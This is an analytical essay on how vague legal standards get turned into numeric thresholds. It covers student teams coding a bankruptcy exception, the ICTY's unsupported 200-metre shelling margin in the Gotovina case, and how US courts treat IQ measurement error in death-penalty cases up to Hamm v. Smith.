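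Every team had up to five hours to turn a provision of the United States Bankruptcy Code into a website that asks people about their debts and tells them whether the provision applies. Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but this provision lists exceptions. Child support, alimony and debts from fraud survive, as do student loans, unless repaying the loans would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

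The researchers chose the passage because it combines a rule with a legal standard. Courts all agree that each kind of debt needs a separate assessment, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan should get an answer about each. The standard, "undue hardship", requires judgement. Most federal appeals courts ask whether repayment would leave the debtor without a "minimal" standard of living, whether this is likely to last, and whether the debtor has made good-faith efforts to repay. Others use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

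Only two of the 15 tools got the rule right, one from the nine computing teams and one from the six mixed teams. These numbers are too small to show whether having a lawyer on the team helps prevent this kind of error, since one more success among the computing teams would have given them the higher success rate.

Several computing teams thought that a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One participant remarked that this didn't seem right, but it was what the text appeared to say, and the team kept it. Other teams thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. In the mixed teams, the law students usually understood the passage, but the software did not reflect their understanding. They wrote outlines and flowcharts for their partners, and some of these left out what should happen to a person with two kinds of debt. The programmers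 then followed the outline, even when the law student asked for something else. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing the result.

The lawyers clearly affected how teams handled the legal standard, though not always for the better. None of the nine computing teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six copied the phrase into a question and left the user to interpret it. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where the phrase concerns employers. One left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as impossible to cancel.

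All six mixed teams noticed the ambiguity. One told users with student loans to consult a lawyer, and the other five made the courts' tests stricter so that a program could apply them. Many of the law students replaced the "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 for a household of four, although courts have often cancelled the loans of people above that line. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges allow debtors small comforts such as a television or a pet.

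The poverty line illustrates the temptation Sheppard described to choose the reading of a standard that is easiest to compute. It has official status and needs only two facts, income and household size. But a family of four with an income of $31,000 and large medical bills fails the test, while one with $29,000 and no rent to pay passes. In this study, the people with legal training made the substitution because they believed that computers needed sharp categories. Escher and colleagues suggest that translating a standard into software may systematically remove leniency, but with only five teams and one statute, this remains a hypothesis, which they leave for later research. A team could also have chosen a number that was too generous.

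Participants did not notice the errors in their tools. Of the 19 computing participants, 16 would have put their tool on a website that gives legal advice, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the use by court clerks.

The mixed team that got the rule right worked differently from the others. Its law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked his partner to explain what each program file did, and by the end was writing his instructions as a series of "if" and "else if" statements. This suggests that lawyers and programmers need to learn some of each other's work, although one team is not enough to prove it. All the participants were inexperienced and had only an afternoon, and the researchers warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years to refine a product.

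### Hildebrandt's argument

The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt describes a problem that more time and better teamwork would not remove. In *Code-Driven Law*, Hildebrandt (2020) uses that term for legal norms or policies written in computer code. She argues that a program works by deduction from conditions (if this is true, do that), which requires terms with a definite scope, so the author of the code has to interpret the law before any case has come up.

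Under written law, a legislature enacts the text, officials later apply it, and a court has the last word on its meaning after hearing from people who disagree. Code that runs by itself combines enactment, interpretation and application in one step. Hildebrandt says that such code "freezes the future", because it cannot adapt to circumstances its authors did not foresee, and "scales the past", because it applies the lessons of earlier decisions to everything that follows. Programmers can add only the exceptions they think of, whereas a judge can apply a word like "reasonable" to an event that nobody imagined.

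She thinks machine learning does not solve this. A car might learn to detect when its driver is tired and report this to an insurer, whose software raises the premium. But someone still has to decide in advance how much fatigue triggers the increase.

Part of this argument applies to any rule, including a speed limit, and people can edit software much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Code differs from a written rule because it can take effect without anyone deciding to apply it. An officer who enforces a written limit can let a driver go, and a court can reject a reading of the statute that leads to 14 tickets in twenty seconds. Self-executing code issues the 14 tickets, and the driver has to find out why and object. Hildebrandt accepts that people can still challenge such decisions in court, and she expects a surge of cases. She adds that these appeals would have to rely on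 ideas such as good faith or unreasonableness, which would bring back the vagueness that the programmers had removed.

### Whether writing it down helps

One reply to Hildebrandt is that people who apply vague law also settle on interpretations, but nobody else can see them. Each of Montana's 190 patrol officers had some idea of when a speed became unreasonable, but drivers had no way to look it up. With a specification such as "35 mph, for at least three readings, one ticket for each run", drivers can see exactly what to object to. Shay and her colleagues similarly recommended that an organisation set standards for automated enforcement and that the code be open to examination.

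This reply is right about secrecy, but it assumes that someone can read the specification and spot what is wrong with it. Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, provides some evidence on this. Its developers showed lawyers a piece of American tax law written in the language. *Catala* (2021) reports that the lawyers grasped the gist after 15 minutes of questions and answers, but many still could not certify that the code did exactly what the law said. The developers think this was because the lawyers were French and did not know the American tax code, and they expect that training would help. A driver who wants to contest a ticket will not have that training or a developer to question.

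Experts can also miss problems. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024) examines numerical rules in European traffic law that have strange mathematical consequences, and finds that lawmakers could have missed some of these even if they had written the rules as code. People may also not check at all. When the researchers presented the speeding experiment, the moderator, Harry Surden, pointed out that the tax software TurboTax contains many judgements about the law, which the American tax authority accepts more or less without question.

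Publishing a threshold also doesn't give a company the authority to make law. Supporters of an approach called Rules as Code would address this by having officials draft rules in a form that machines can process. COHUBICOL, Hildebrandt's research project, finds no settled agreement on what the approach is or should be. Hildebrandt asks whether a law written in code would count as legislation if legislators and their voters couldn't read it.

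Worked examples may be easier to check than code. Escher and colleagues found the errors in the bankruptcy tools by inventing debtors with different combinations of debts and comparing each tool's answers with the law. A lawyer who cannot program could do the same, and a legislator could decide from the twenty speeds above how many tickets the driver deserves. Courts disagree about what counts as "undue hardship", but examples would at least show which debtors a tool rejects.

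## The 200-metre margin in the trial of General Gotovina

Judges, like programmers, may have to apply a law that supplies no number. In 2011 three judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), the United Nations court in The Hague for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, had to decide what an army had been aiming at when it fired shells sixteen years earlier. They measured how far the shells had landed from military targets and set a margin of 200 metres. They sentenced General Gotovina to 24 years in prison. The next year the appeal judges freed him after finding that the figure had no basis in the evidence.

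### Four towns under fire

On 4 August 1995 the Croatian army began Operation Storm, an offensive to take control of the Krajina, a region of Croatia where Serbs had proclaimed their own republic. General Ante Gotovina commanded the southern part of the offensive. On 2 August he had ordered his artillery to strike the enemy's front line, command posts and gun positions, and to put the towns of Knin, Benkovac, Obrovac and Gračac "under artillery fire". At least 900 shells and rockets fell on Knin in a day and a half, and at least 150 each on Benkovac and Gračac. The trial judges found that at least 20,000 civilians fled the four towns.

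The laws of war let an army shell a military target inside a town if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage. The army may not aim at civilians or their property, or treat the whole town as one target, which lawyers call an indiscriminate attack. This standard sets no distance. To apply it, a court has to find out what the gunners were trying to hit.

Gotovina's order did not settle this. The appeal judgment, ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Ante Gotovina and Mladen Markač* (2012), summarises how witnesses interpreted it. Harry Konings, a Dutch officer and artillery expert, thought soldiers might take it as permission to fire at random. Geoffrey Corn, an expert on the laws of war in military operations, found it "open to several interpretations" because it could mean shelling the towns as a whole or shelling military targets already identified in them. Marko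 Rajčić, Gotovina's chief of artillery, who had carried out the order, said he took it to mean the identified targets. To decide whether to believe him, the trial judges looked at where the shells had landed.

### The trial judges' rule

In each of the four towns, the trial judges listed the places that the Croatian army could have regarded as military targets. They then located as many impacts as the evidence allowed and measured the distance from each to the nearest target. In every case, they concluded that the gunners had aimed at that target if the distance was 200 metres or less, and counted the impact as a sign of indiscriminate fire if it was more.

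Distance was therefore a proxy for the gunners' aim, and 200 metres was the threshold. These are some of the impacts beyond it:

| Where the shells landed | Distance from the nearest artillery target |
|---|---|
| Near the hospital in Knin (at least four) | about 450 m |
| Near the cemetery in Knin (at least one) | about 700 m |
| Two factories and a cold store in Benkovac | about 700 m |
| Pine woods near Benkovac | at least 500 m |
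| Near a witness's house in Gračac | about 800 m |
| A factory in Obrovac | about 450 m |

According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, the trial judges concluded that Croatian forces had "treated the towns themselves as targets for artillery fire". They rejected Rajčić's account of the order. They also found that Croatian leaders had planned to remove the Serb population by force, and that the shelling was a large part of how they did it. The judges sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and Mladen Markač, who commanded the special police, to 18, and acquitted a third defendant, Ivan Čermak.

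The two halves of the rule need different support. It may be reasonable to assume that a shell landing close to a target was aimed at it, but a court can't conclude that a shell landing farther away was aimed at something else unless it knows how often well-aimed shells land that far off.

The result of applying the 200-metre margin also depended on which sites the Croatian army had been firing at. Three shells landed in an empty field in Knin, in front of a UN compound. The judges counted them as unlawful because they fell more than 200 metres from anything the army had fired at. But at ICTY's *Appeals Hearing* (2012), Gotovina's lawyer Gregory Kehoe pointed out that two other Serb military sites, a barracks and a monastery that housed a police headquarters, were less than 200 metres away. If the army had been firing at either, shells could lawfully have landed in about half of the field.

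Kehoe called this result absurd, but it has some logic, because a shell can count as a near miss on a barracks only if the gunners were aiming at the barracks. If the rule had survived, though, it would have rewarded commanders for drawing up long target lists, because each extra target would have added a circle of about 12.6 hectares in which they did not have to explain a stray shell.

### Three witnesses on accuracy

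Konings gave the most detailed evidence, describing a 155 mm shell fired from 14.5 kilometres away. Factors within the gun and ammunition could move the point of impact by up to 55 metres in range and 5 metres sideways. External factors, such as muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density, could each move it by a further 18 to 60 metres.

The total error depends on how these figures are combined. Kehoe added the largest ones, as if every error pushed the shell the same way, and got 55 + 4 × 60 = 295 metres. But independent errors partly cancel out, so engineers usually take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives at most 132 metres. Neither total applies directly to Knin, because the Croatian army fired 130 mm guns at the town from 25 to 27 kilometres away. Konings considered the two types of gun comparable but said that errors grow with distance.

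Rajčić gave estimates for the relevant gun at nearly the relevant distance. For a 130 mm gun firing at 26 kilometres, he put the error at about 15 metres "along the axis", presumably meaning sideways, and 70 to 75 metres in distance. He does not seem to have accounted for the wind and the other external factors that Konings listed.

Andrew Leslie, a Canadian officer who was in Knin with the UN during the attack, said a first shot landing within 400 metres of the target would be acceptable. He was the only witness to give a figure for the army's rocket launchers as well as its guns. The others said only that the rockets covered a wider area. But the prosecution had not called him as an artillery expert, and the trial judges could not tell which of Konings's factors he had considered. His figure was also a standard for an acceptable first shot, not a measurement of where shells usually fall.

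None of the three mentioned 200 metres. Halving Leslie's figure gives 200 metres, and tripling Rajčić's gives a figure close to it, but the trial judges did not say they had done either.

### Why the appeal judges rejected the figure

The five appeal judges agreed that the 200-metre figure was a mistake, though they disagreed about almost everything else in the case. The presiding judge, Theodor Meron, said in his courtroom summary (ICTY, *Appeals Judgement*, 2012) that the trial judgment contained no indication that any evidence had suggested such a margin.

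The written judgment identifies two errors. The trial judges adopted a figure that they had not linked to any evidence, and they did not explain how they had arrived at it. The second is an error even if the figure is right, because ICTY judges must give a reasoned opinion. Reasons give the parties something specific to answer, which a number alone does not. If the trial judges had written that they were tripling Rajčić's figure to allow for the weather, for example, the defence could have replied that rockets scatter more than shells.

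The appeal judges also objected to using one figure for all four towns. The guns were about 19 kilometres from Benkovac, 23 from Gračac and up to 27 from Knin. For Obrovac, the trial judges had made no finding about the type of weapon or its distance. The trial judges had accepted Konings's evidence that distance and weather affect accuracy, and had rejected Leslie's 400 metres partly because he had not accounted for such factors, but they did not account for them in their own margin either.

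The prosecution defended the 200 metres as a generous maximum that favoured Gotovina, because the trial judges had treated every shell that landed within it as lawful. But the judges had not justified the margin that way. It was also generous only if it was wider than the real scatter of the guns, and the prosecution had not proved what that scatter was. The British police chiefs give no evidence for their "10% plus 2 mph" either, but they use it only to spare drivers who have already broken a known limit, whereas the 200-metre margin helped to prove guilt and so needed much better support.

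Gotovina's lawyers also complained that they first saw the 200-metre figure in the judgment that convicted him. The appeal judges dismissed this complaint, holding that the way a court weighs evidence is not part of the charge and that trial judges need not put their findings to witnesses in advance. That may be right in law, but Konings, Rajčić and Leslie all gave evidence, and any of them could have told the court, if asked, whether 200 metres was sensible.

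### How many stray shells to expect

The following calculation is an illustration, not one the court made. Artillery officers often describe scatter by the "probable error", the distance, long or short, within which half of the shots fall. Suppose that Rajčić's 70 to 75 metres was a probable error and that errors follow a normal distribution. The probable error is then 0.6745 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 104 to 111 metres. A miss of 200 metres would be 1.8 to 1.9 standard deviations, and about 5 to 7% of properly aimed shells would land at least that far long or short.

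For the 900 shells fired at Knin, this means 49 to 65 stray ones. The trial judges found that at least 50, or 5.6%, had landed too far from any target. The proportion for all four towns is nearly the same. The defence's *Appellant's Brief of Ante Gotovina* (Kehoe, Misetic and colleagues, 2011) counts about 1,205 rounds, of which the trial judges had treated 66, or 5.5%, as unlawful. It seems that ordinary scatter could account for every disputed shell.

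But according to the trial judges, the 50 shells in Knin fell 300 to 700 metres from the nearest target, well beyond the 200-metre line. Under a bell curve, the expected number of shells drops quickly at such distances. That number also depends on what share of shells Rajčić meant his figure to cover. The appeal judgment calls the figure an "error range" without specifying the share.

| If "70 to 75 metres" is... | Expected beyond 200 m, of 900 | Beyond 300 m | Beyond 400 m |
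|---|---|---|---|
| the distance that half of shots stay within | 49 to 65 | 3 to 6 | fewer than 1 |
| one standard deviation (about 68% stay within it) | 4 to 7 | fewer than 1 | almost none |
| the largest possible error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On every reading, 50 shells beyond 300 metres is far too many. This supports the trial judges' conclusion, though not their method.

The count of 50 is doubtful. The trial judges concluded that about 40 of the shells landed near the headquarters of the European monitors. Kehoe and colleagues objected that the evidence for all 40 came from one witness, who had counted them while riding through Knin in an armoured UN vehicle. The witness's colleague in the same vehicle did not confirm the number. Without those 40, about ten disputed shells remain, compared with the three to six predicted in the first row of the table. Five of the ten landed by the hospital and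 the cemetery, more than 400 metres from a target, where the table predicts fewer than one. There may also have been more than 50 stray shells, because the trial judges could establish exactly where only some of the 900 shells landed.

The result also depends on how accurate the weapons were. With a probable error of about 106 metres instead of 70 to 75, scatter alone would make around 50 of 900 shells miss by more than 300 metres and about 10 by more than 400. Rockets or a strong wind might well increase the error that much. Even then, the chance that any of the 900 would miss by 700 metres is below one in a hundred.

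The calculation also treats each shell's error as independent, but a crew with the wrong wind speed or the wrong coordinates will miss in the same direction every time. A single mistake could therefore put forty shells in the same wrong place. On the other hand, measuring to the nearest target makes the gunners look more accurate than they were, because a shell that misses its own target by 400 metres may land beside another one.

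The direction of a miss also matters. If Rajčić's 15 metres referred to sideways error, the shells would fall in a long, narrow strip along the line of fire, but the trial judges drew circles around the targets. A shell that landed 150 metres to the side of its target, ten times the sideways error, would pass their test, while one that landed 210 metres beyond it would fail, although misses that long are fairly common on the first reading of his evidence. An expert who knew the position of each gun and crater could have used this pattern to tell stray shells from deliberate ones much more reliably than any single radius could.

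### What remained without the number

Three of the five appeal judges held that the finding of unlawful attacks could not stand without the 200-metre figure. They wrote that without an established range of error, they could not rule out that the army had aimed every shell at a legitimate target. They added that the army might have fired at moving targets in Knin. Military vehicles had passed through the town, a shell had hit a police car, and the army had 22 artillery observation points in the mountains. The prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so these possibilities counted in Gotovina's favour.

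This explanation does not cover the other towns, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac, where the same three judges accepted that there was no sign of moving targets. They could therefore explain the shells that fell 700 metres from a target in Benkovac and 800 metres from one in Gračac only by an unknown margin of error.

Judge Carmel Agius concentrated in his dissent on shells that landed far from any target. He agreed that the 200-metre margin was an error, but not that the evidence about impacts had to be discarded too. No witness had given a margin above 400 metres, and Leslie's 400 was for a first shot. A shell that landed 700 metres from any target is therefore suspicious whether the true margin is 100 metres or 400. Agius accused the majority of raising the margin "ad infinitum", which would make it practically impossible to prove an indiscriminate attack from where the shells fell.

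He is right that a court can rule out extreme misses without knowing the exact margin, and the illustration above supports him on the farthest shells. But the defence said at the hearing that only 13 of about 1,200 shells had landed more than 400 metres from a target, five of them in Knin, and the appeal judges noted that the prosecution had not disputed this. A faulty charge, a misread coordinate or a target missing from the court's list could explain some of the 13. Even if gunners deliberately fired a few of these at civilians, that would not show that Gotovina had ordered them to treat whole towns as targets.

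Some of Agius's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that the army plotted its targets with ten-digit coordinates, accurate to within a metre, but shells scatter around a target even when its location is known precisely. He also asked how an army that could hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres, though one hit on a car among 900 shells may have been luck.

Under the tribunal's rules, appeal judges who find that a trial court applied the wrong legal standard must state the right one and apply it to the evidence. In his dissent, Judge Fausto Pocar asked whether the majority thought the correct standard was 400 metres, 100 metres or 0 metres, and found no answer. He also thought it wrong to overturn a judgment of more than 1,300 pages in a few paragraphs.

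Whether Pocar is right depends on whether the 200 metres was a finding of fact or a legal presumption. If it was an estimate of how far well-aimed shells stray, it was a finding of fact, and appeal judges with no evidence for a better figure were right not to invent one. Pocar saw it as a presumption that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target was lawful, and the trial judges did use it that way. The majority could at least have helped judges in later shelling cases by saying whether a court may adopt such a presumption and what evidence it would need first.

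Both dissenters also stressed evidence that did not depend on the 200-metre margin. Four days before the attack, at a meeting with Croatia's president on the island of Brioni, Gotovina had said that if ordered to strike Knin, "we will destroy it in its entirety in a few hours". Some of his units reported firing in the general direction of towns. Seven witnesses who had been in Knin described shelling all over the town. Leslie testified that he and his fellow officers "couldn't fathom" what the Croatian army was aiming at, according to the news agency SENSE's report *Croatian Artillery Was 'Baffling'*. The army had also fired 12 shells at an apartment block in a residential area because the Serb leader Milan Martić might have been inside, an attack the trial judges considered disproportionate.

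The majority replied that the trial judges had found most of this evidence ambiguous. The trial judges had noted that the firing reports were incomplete and partly in code, and that many witnesses had little training in artillery. They had relied on such evidence only in combination with the impacts. According to the defence, UN military observers who inspected Knin afterwards found only three to five shells outside the immediate vicinity of military targets, and the trial judges did not find that the shelling had killed or injured any civilian. The prosecution said there was no such finding because of how it had framed the charges.

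The dissenters reasonably argue that several ambiguous pieces of evidence can be convincing together. But the trial judges had used the 200-metre figure to interpret the other pieces. They disbelieved Rajčić because of it, and it led them to read the order and the firing reports as instructions to shell whole towns. Once the figure was rejected, the remaining evidence had to be weighed again. The majority did so briefly and acquitted both men. They could have sent the case back for a new trial, but Judge Patrick Robinson, who voted with them, thought this would be unduly oppressive so long after the events.

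### How inaccurate a gun may be

A large margin of error helps a defendant by making it harder to infer that gunners meant to hit the place where a shell landed, but it also raises the question of whether they should have fired such a weapon into a town at all. The prosecution first argued that the Croatian guns and rockets were too imprecise to fire into a town. The trial judges instead treated them as so precise that a shell more than 200 metres off target was evidence of intent, as Kehoe and colleagues complained. In a footnote, the judges acknowledged that if inaccuracy did explain impacts up to 700 metres away, they would have to consider whether an army could use such weapons against targets in a town.

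The appeal judges did not decide that question. The prosecution argued at the hearing that some artillery was inherently indiscriminate in a town, but the judges declined to consider the argument because it was not in the prosecution's written submissions. They said in a footnote that they took no position on whether using weapons with particular ranges of error would be lawful.

The case therefore did not set a performance tolerance, a limit on how far an army's shells may scatter when it fires into a town. Neither Gotovina's acquittal nor the rejection of the 200-metre figure made larger errors, such as 400 metres, lawful. Until a court or a treaty sets such a limit, an army with less accurate guns will have an easier legal defence when its shells hit a hospital, because more of its misses will look accidental.

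## The IQ score of 70 and the death penalty in the United States

American courts also deal with a margin of error when a prisoner facing execution has taken an IQ test. This margin comes from published data about the test, whereas the judges in Gotovina's trial never explained their margin of 200 metres. Even so, American judges have disagreed for more than a decade about how to use the IQ margin and who should benefit from it.

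In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" forbids executing people with intellectual disability. Justice Anthony Kennedy later explained in *Hall v. Florida* (2014) that such people are less to blame, and less likely to be deterred by the threat of execution, because they are less able to learn from experience, reason logically and control their impulses. The *Atkins* court largely left it to the states to decide who counts as intellectually disabled.

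### Where the 70 came from

Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability by three criteria: significantly subaverage intellectual functioning, deficits in adaptive functioning (coping with the demands of daily life), and onset before adulthood. When a state writes the first criterion into law, it becomes a legal standard, with the IQ score as its proxy.

Publishers scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is about 15. By convention, "significantly subaverage" means at least two standard deviations below the average, or a score of 70 or lower. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score that low. The threshold is therefore based on how rare a score is, not on blame or deterrence.

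Clinicians treated the figure as approximate. In *Atkins* the justices quoted one definition that put the upper limit at "approximately 70" and another that put it between 70 and 75. Some states adopted a fixed cut-off, including Kentucky and Virginia, whose legislatures enacted it. Florida's statute mentioned only two standard deviations, and legislative staff had written that the limit could extend to 75. The Florida Supreme Court nevertheless ruled in 2007 that a prisoner who scored above 70 could not present any other evidence of disability. In Alabama, where the legislature had not acted, the state's highest court adopted "an IQ of 70 or below" in 2002.

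### How a score becomes a range

The same person would get different scores on different days. Kennedy's list of reasons includes the person's health, practice from earlier tests, the examiner's manner, subjective marking and lucky guesses. Psychologists call the average a person would get over many independent repetitions the "true" score. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and that average. Publishers calculate it by multiplying the standard deviation of scores by the square root of one minus the test's reliability. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.972, the standard error is 2.5.

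A range of one standard error on either side of the score covers the true score about 68% of the time, and a range of two covers it about 95% of the time. With a standard error of 2.5 points, these ranges for a score of 71 are 68.5 to 73.5 and 66 to 76.

### Hall v. Florida

Freddie Lee Hall was on death row for a murder committed in 1978. Before *Atkins*, a sentencing judge found substantial evidence that he had been intellectually disabled all his life, but sentenced him to death anyway. Over 40 years he had nine IQ evaluations, with scores from 60 to 80. The Florida court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons. Because the remaining scores ranged from 71 to 80, he could not present other evidence of intellectual disability.

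The Supreme Court ruled for Hall by five votes to four. Kennedy wrote that Florida's cut-off wrongly treated the score as conclusive, although experts would consider other evidence, and ignored the score's imprecision. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," he wrote. If a prisoner's score falls within the test's margin of error, he must be able to present other evidence, including evidence about his daily life. Hall had not challenged fixed cut-offs of 75 or higher, and the court did not rule on states that used them.

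Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the majority had assumed an error of five points for every test. The standard error of Hall's most recent test was 2.16, so a score of 75 on that test has a 95% range of about 70.8 to 79.2, which excludes 70. Yet Kennedy's opinion suggests that a prisoner with a score of 75 may present other evidence. Alito could not tell whether the new rule depended on a score of 75, a range of one standard error or a range of two.

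Alito also argued that the decision changed the burden of proof. States may require a prisoner to prove that he is more likely than not disabled. If someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2, Alito put the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below at roughly 17%. With a score of 74, it is about 2.5%. A prisoner could therefore meet the first criterion when the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below is far less than 50%. But a range that reaches 70 only lets the prisoner present more evidence, and he still has to prove that he is disabled, so the objection is weaker than it would be if the range decided the case.

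The strict cut-off resolved measurement error in the state's favor. Someone whose true IQ is exactly 70 has about an even chance of scoring 70 or lower on a single test. Alito replied that Florida let prisoners take several tests, and one score of 70 or below was enough to continue their claim. With five tests, the same person would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one such score if the tests' errors are independent, a question that became important in a later case.

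In *Moore v. Texas* (2017), a prisoner scored 74, with a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court reasoned that depression and poor effort had probably lowered his score, so his true IQ was in the upper part of the range. The Supreme Court held that judges may not narrow a test's range for reasons like these.

### Five scores for Joseph Smith

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm, Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections v. Smith* (2026) concerned Joseph Smith, who murdered Durk Van Dam during a robbery in 1997. Smith had taken five IQ tests and never scored 70 or below.

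| Test | Score | Range reported in the opinions |
|---|---|---|
| At school | 75 | none |
| At school | 74 | none |
| For his sentencing, 1998 | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| By his own expert | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| By the state's expert, 2017 | 74 | 70 to 79 |

These ranges can't be compared directly because they use different confidence levels. The range for the 72 extends one standard error, or 3 points, on either side of the score, while the last two are 95% ranges. The 95% range for the 72 would be about 66 to 78. For the last score, the 95% range includes 70, but the 90% range, which Justice Clarence Thomas quoted, is 71 to 78. *Hall* did not settle which level courts must use.

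A federal judge called this a close case in 2021. She found that the scores could not rule out a disability, considered evidence about Smith's daily life, and decided that Smith was intellectually disabled. The appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that Smith needed to show only that the lower end of his range reached 70. When the Supreme Court asked whether one low score had been enough, the appeals court said it had looked at all the evidence "holistically". The justices then agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several scores.

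On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding it, saying in a single sentence that it should not have taken it. Oyez's case summary, *Hamm v. Smith*, gives the vote as five to four. The Arc, a disability organisation that supported Smith in court, notes in *Hamm v. Smith Explained* that the lower court's ruling stands, so he remains protected from execution.

### Alabama's methods

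Alabama's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2025) argues that a single score of 72 may be ambiguous, but five scores above 70 are not. Random errors tend to cancel out, and experts on both sides had testified that several consistent scores are more reliable than one. Alabama wanted courts to combine the scores and suggested several ways to do it, but didn't insist on any of them.

At the hearing in December 2025, Chief Justice John Roberts tested this with a hypothetical prisoner who had scored 69, 68, 69, 69 and 75. According to JURIST's legal news report *Hamm v. Smith*, Alabama's lawyer suggested relying heavily on the highest score, and Roberts called this "a little results-oriented". The table applies Alabama's simpler methods to both men.

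| Method | Smith | Roberts's example |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 74 | 69 |
| Mean | 74.6 | 70 |
| Overlap of all ranges, at 5 points either side | 73 to 77 | 70 to 73 |
| Highest score | 78 | 75 |

All four methods put Smith above 70, but in Roberts's example only the highest score clearly puts the person above 70. A state that can choose the method after seeing the scores can therefore usually find one that permits an execution.

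Another flaw of the overlap method is that its range narrows as the scores disagree more. Alabama imagined a prisoner with ten or twenty scores of 75, and said his chance of having an IQ of 70 or less would be negligible by any method. But each score's range would run from 70 to 80, so the overlap would too, and would include 70. Smith's scores are lower on average, yet his overlap goes no lower than 73.

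### Whether the tests share their errors

The mean avoids that problem, but someone still has to calculate its margin of error. Suppose each of Smith's five tests had a standard error of 2.5. The standard error of the mean would then be 2.5 × √((1 + 4ρ)/5), where ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two tests.

| Errors on the five tests | Standard error of the mean | 95% range around 74.6 |
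|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 1.1 | 72.4 to 76.8 |
| Half shared (ρ = 0.5) | 1.9 | 70.8 to 78.4 |
| Entirely shared (ρ = 1) | 2.5 | 69.7 to 79.5 |

So 70 is outside the range under the first assumption but inside it under the last. It enters the range when ρ reaches about 0.85, or just over 0.5 if the standard error of each test is 3, as it was for the score of 72. No Alabama statute specifies which assumption a court should make.

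Smith's five scores provide some evidence that the tests' errors were largely independent. If the tests had shared all their error, he would have scored the same every time. Instead, his scores have a standard deviation of 2.2, close to what independent errors of 2.5 would produce. But an error that moved all five scores by the same amount would not affect this spread. Kennedy had warned in *Hall* that a flawed test can produce consistent scores. Alabama replied that different examiners had tested Smith over some forty years and that nobody had identified a common flaw.

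Even if the errors in Smith's scores were entirely shared across tests, the chance that his true IQ is 70 or below would be only about 3%, assuming all true scores were equally likely before testing. He therefore could not win on these scores alone if he had to prove an IQ of 70 or below. Whether the errors are shared matters only if he may continue with his claim whenever a true IQ of 70 remains possible.

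### Practice, old norms and composite scores

In his *Hamm* dissent, Alito argued that higher scores are usually more accurate, because anxiety, lack of sleep or poor effort can lower a score and he saw "no reason why" a score would overestimate intelligence. But Kennedy's list in *Hall* included two reasons, practice and lucky guesses. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that supported Smith's side, warns that repeated testing can inflate scores. Practice doesn't obviously explain Smith's results, though, since he scored 78 on the fourth test and 74 on the fifth.

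Outdated test norms are a more plausible source of shared error, although none of the opinions in Smith's case discusses them. A publisher norms a test by giving it to a sample of people and setting their average score at 100. For much of the twentieth century, Americans' performance rose by roughly three IQ points a decade, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. A person who takes a test normed ten years earlier may therefore score about three points too high. If all five of Smith's scores were three points too high, his corrected mean would be 71.6, and the 95% range, 69.4 to 73.8, would include 70 even if the remaining errors were independent. The opinions do not give the age of each test's norms, so they do not show whether this happened.

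A composite score, the most rigorous of the methods Alito recommended, treats the five tests as parts of one large test and measures how unusual the total is. Few people score low on every part, so someone who does will rank lower than the mean of the scores suggests. The result depends on how strongly the tests correlate across the population. With a correlation of 0.9, Smith's composite would be about 73.5, with a 95% range of 71.2 to 75.8. With a correlation of 0.8, it would be about 72.3, with a range of 69.9 to 74.7, which just includes 70. Both calculations assume a standard error of 2.5 and independent errors. Alabama said that a composite would not help Smith but acknowledged that the necessary data may not exist.

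This probably explains a claim that Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, that when several scores are close to the boundary, the true score may be even lower. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, which normally has the opposite effect, because a very low score is likely to be partly bad luck and the best estimate is closer to 100. Alabama noted that the association's only source was an example with two scores of 70, whose composite would indeed be slightly below 70.

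### What the justices wrote

Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the case was a poor one for choosing among such methods. None of the three experts had calculated a median, mean or composite, and Alabama had not asked the lower courts to require one. She knew of no legislature or court that had adopted Alabama's rule. She also defended the trial judge's approach. Under guidance in an American Psychological Association handbook, clinicians may look at the 95% range of each score and then interpret the whole set using clinical judgement, and Sotomayor found that the trial judge had done much the same with the experts' help.

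Alito thought the court should have given guidance. He would let courts use a composite, a median or an expert's opinion about where the scores cluster, and reject a claim if the result is above 70. He objected most strongly to relying on the lower end of the lowest score's range. Values near the middle of a range are more likely than those at its ends, so the lower courts had relied on the least plausible part of what was probably the least accurate score. He imagined a pupil tested every year who scores 100 or in the 90s ten times, in the 80s once and 71 once. Under the appeals court's 2023 reasoning, a judge could not reject this person's claim on the scores alone.

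Alito's criticism of the 2023 reasoning is convincing, but Sotomayor pointed out that the Supreme Court had already set that decision aside. Alito also criticized the later decision. The trial judge had written that Smith's problems in daily life were so severe that "his actual functioning is lower" than his scores. Alito thought this repeated the Texas court's mistake in the other direction, by using facts about Smith to move his IQ within the range. Sotomayor replied that the judge had accepted the full ranges and then weighed other evidence about Smith's intellectual functioning.

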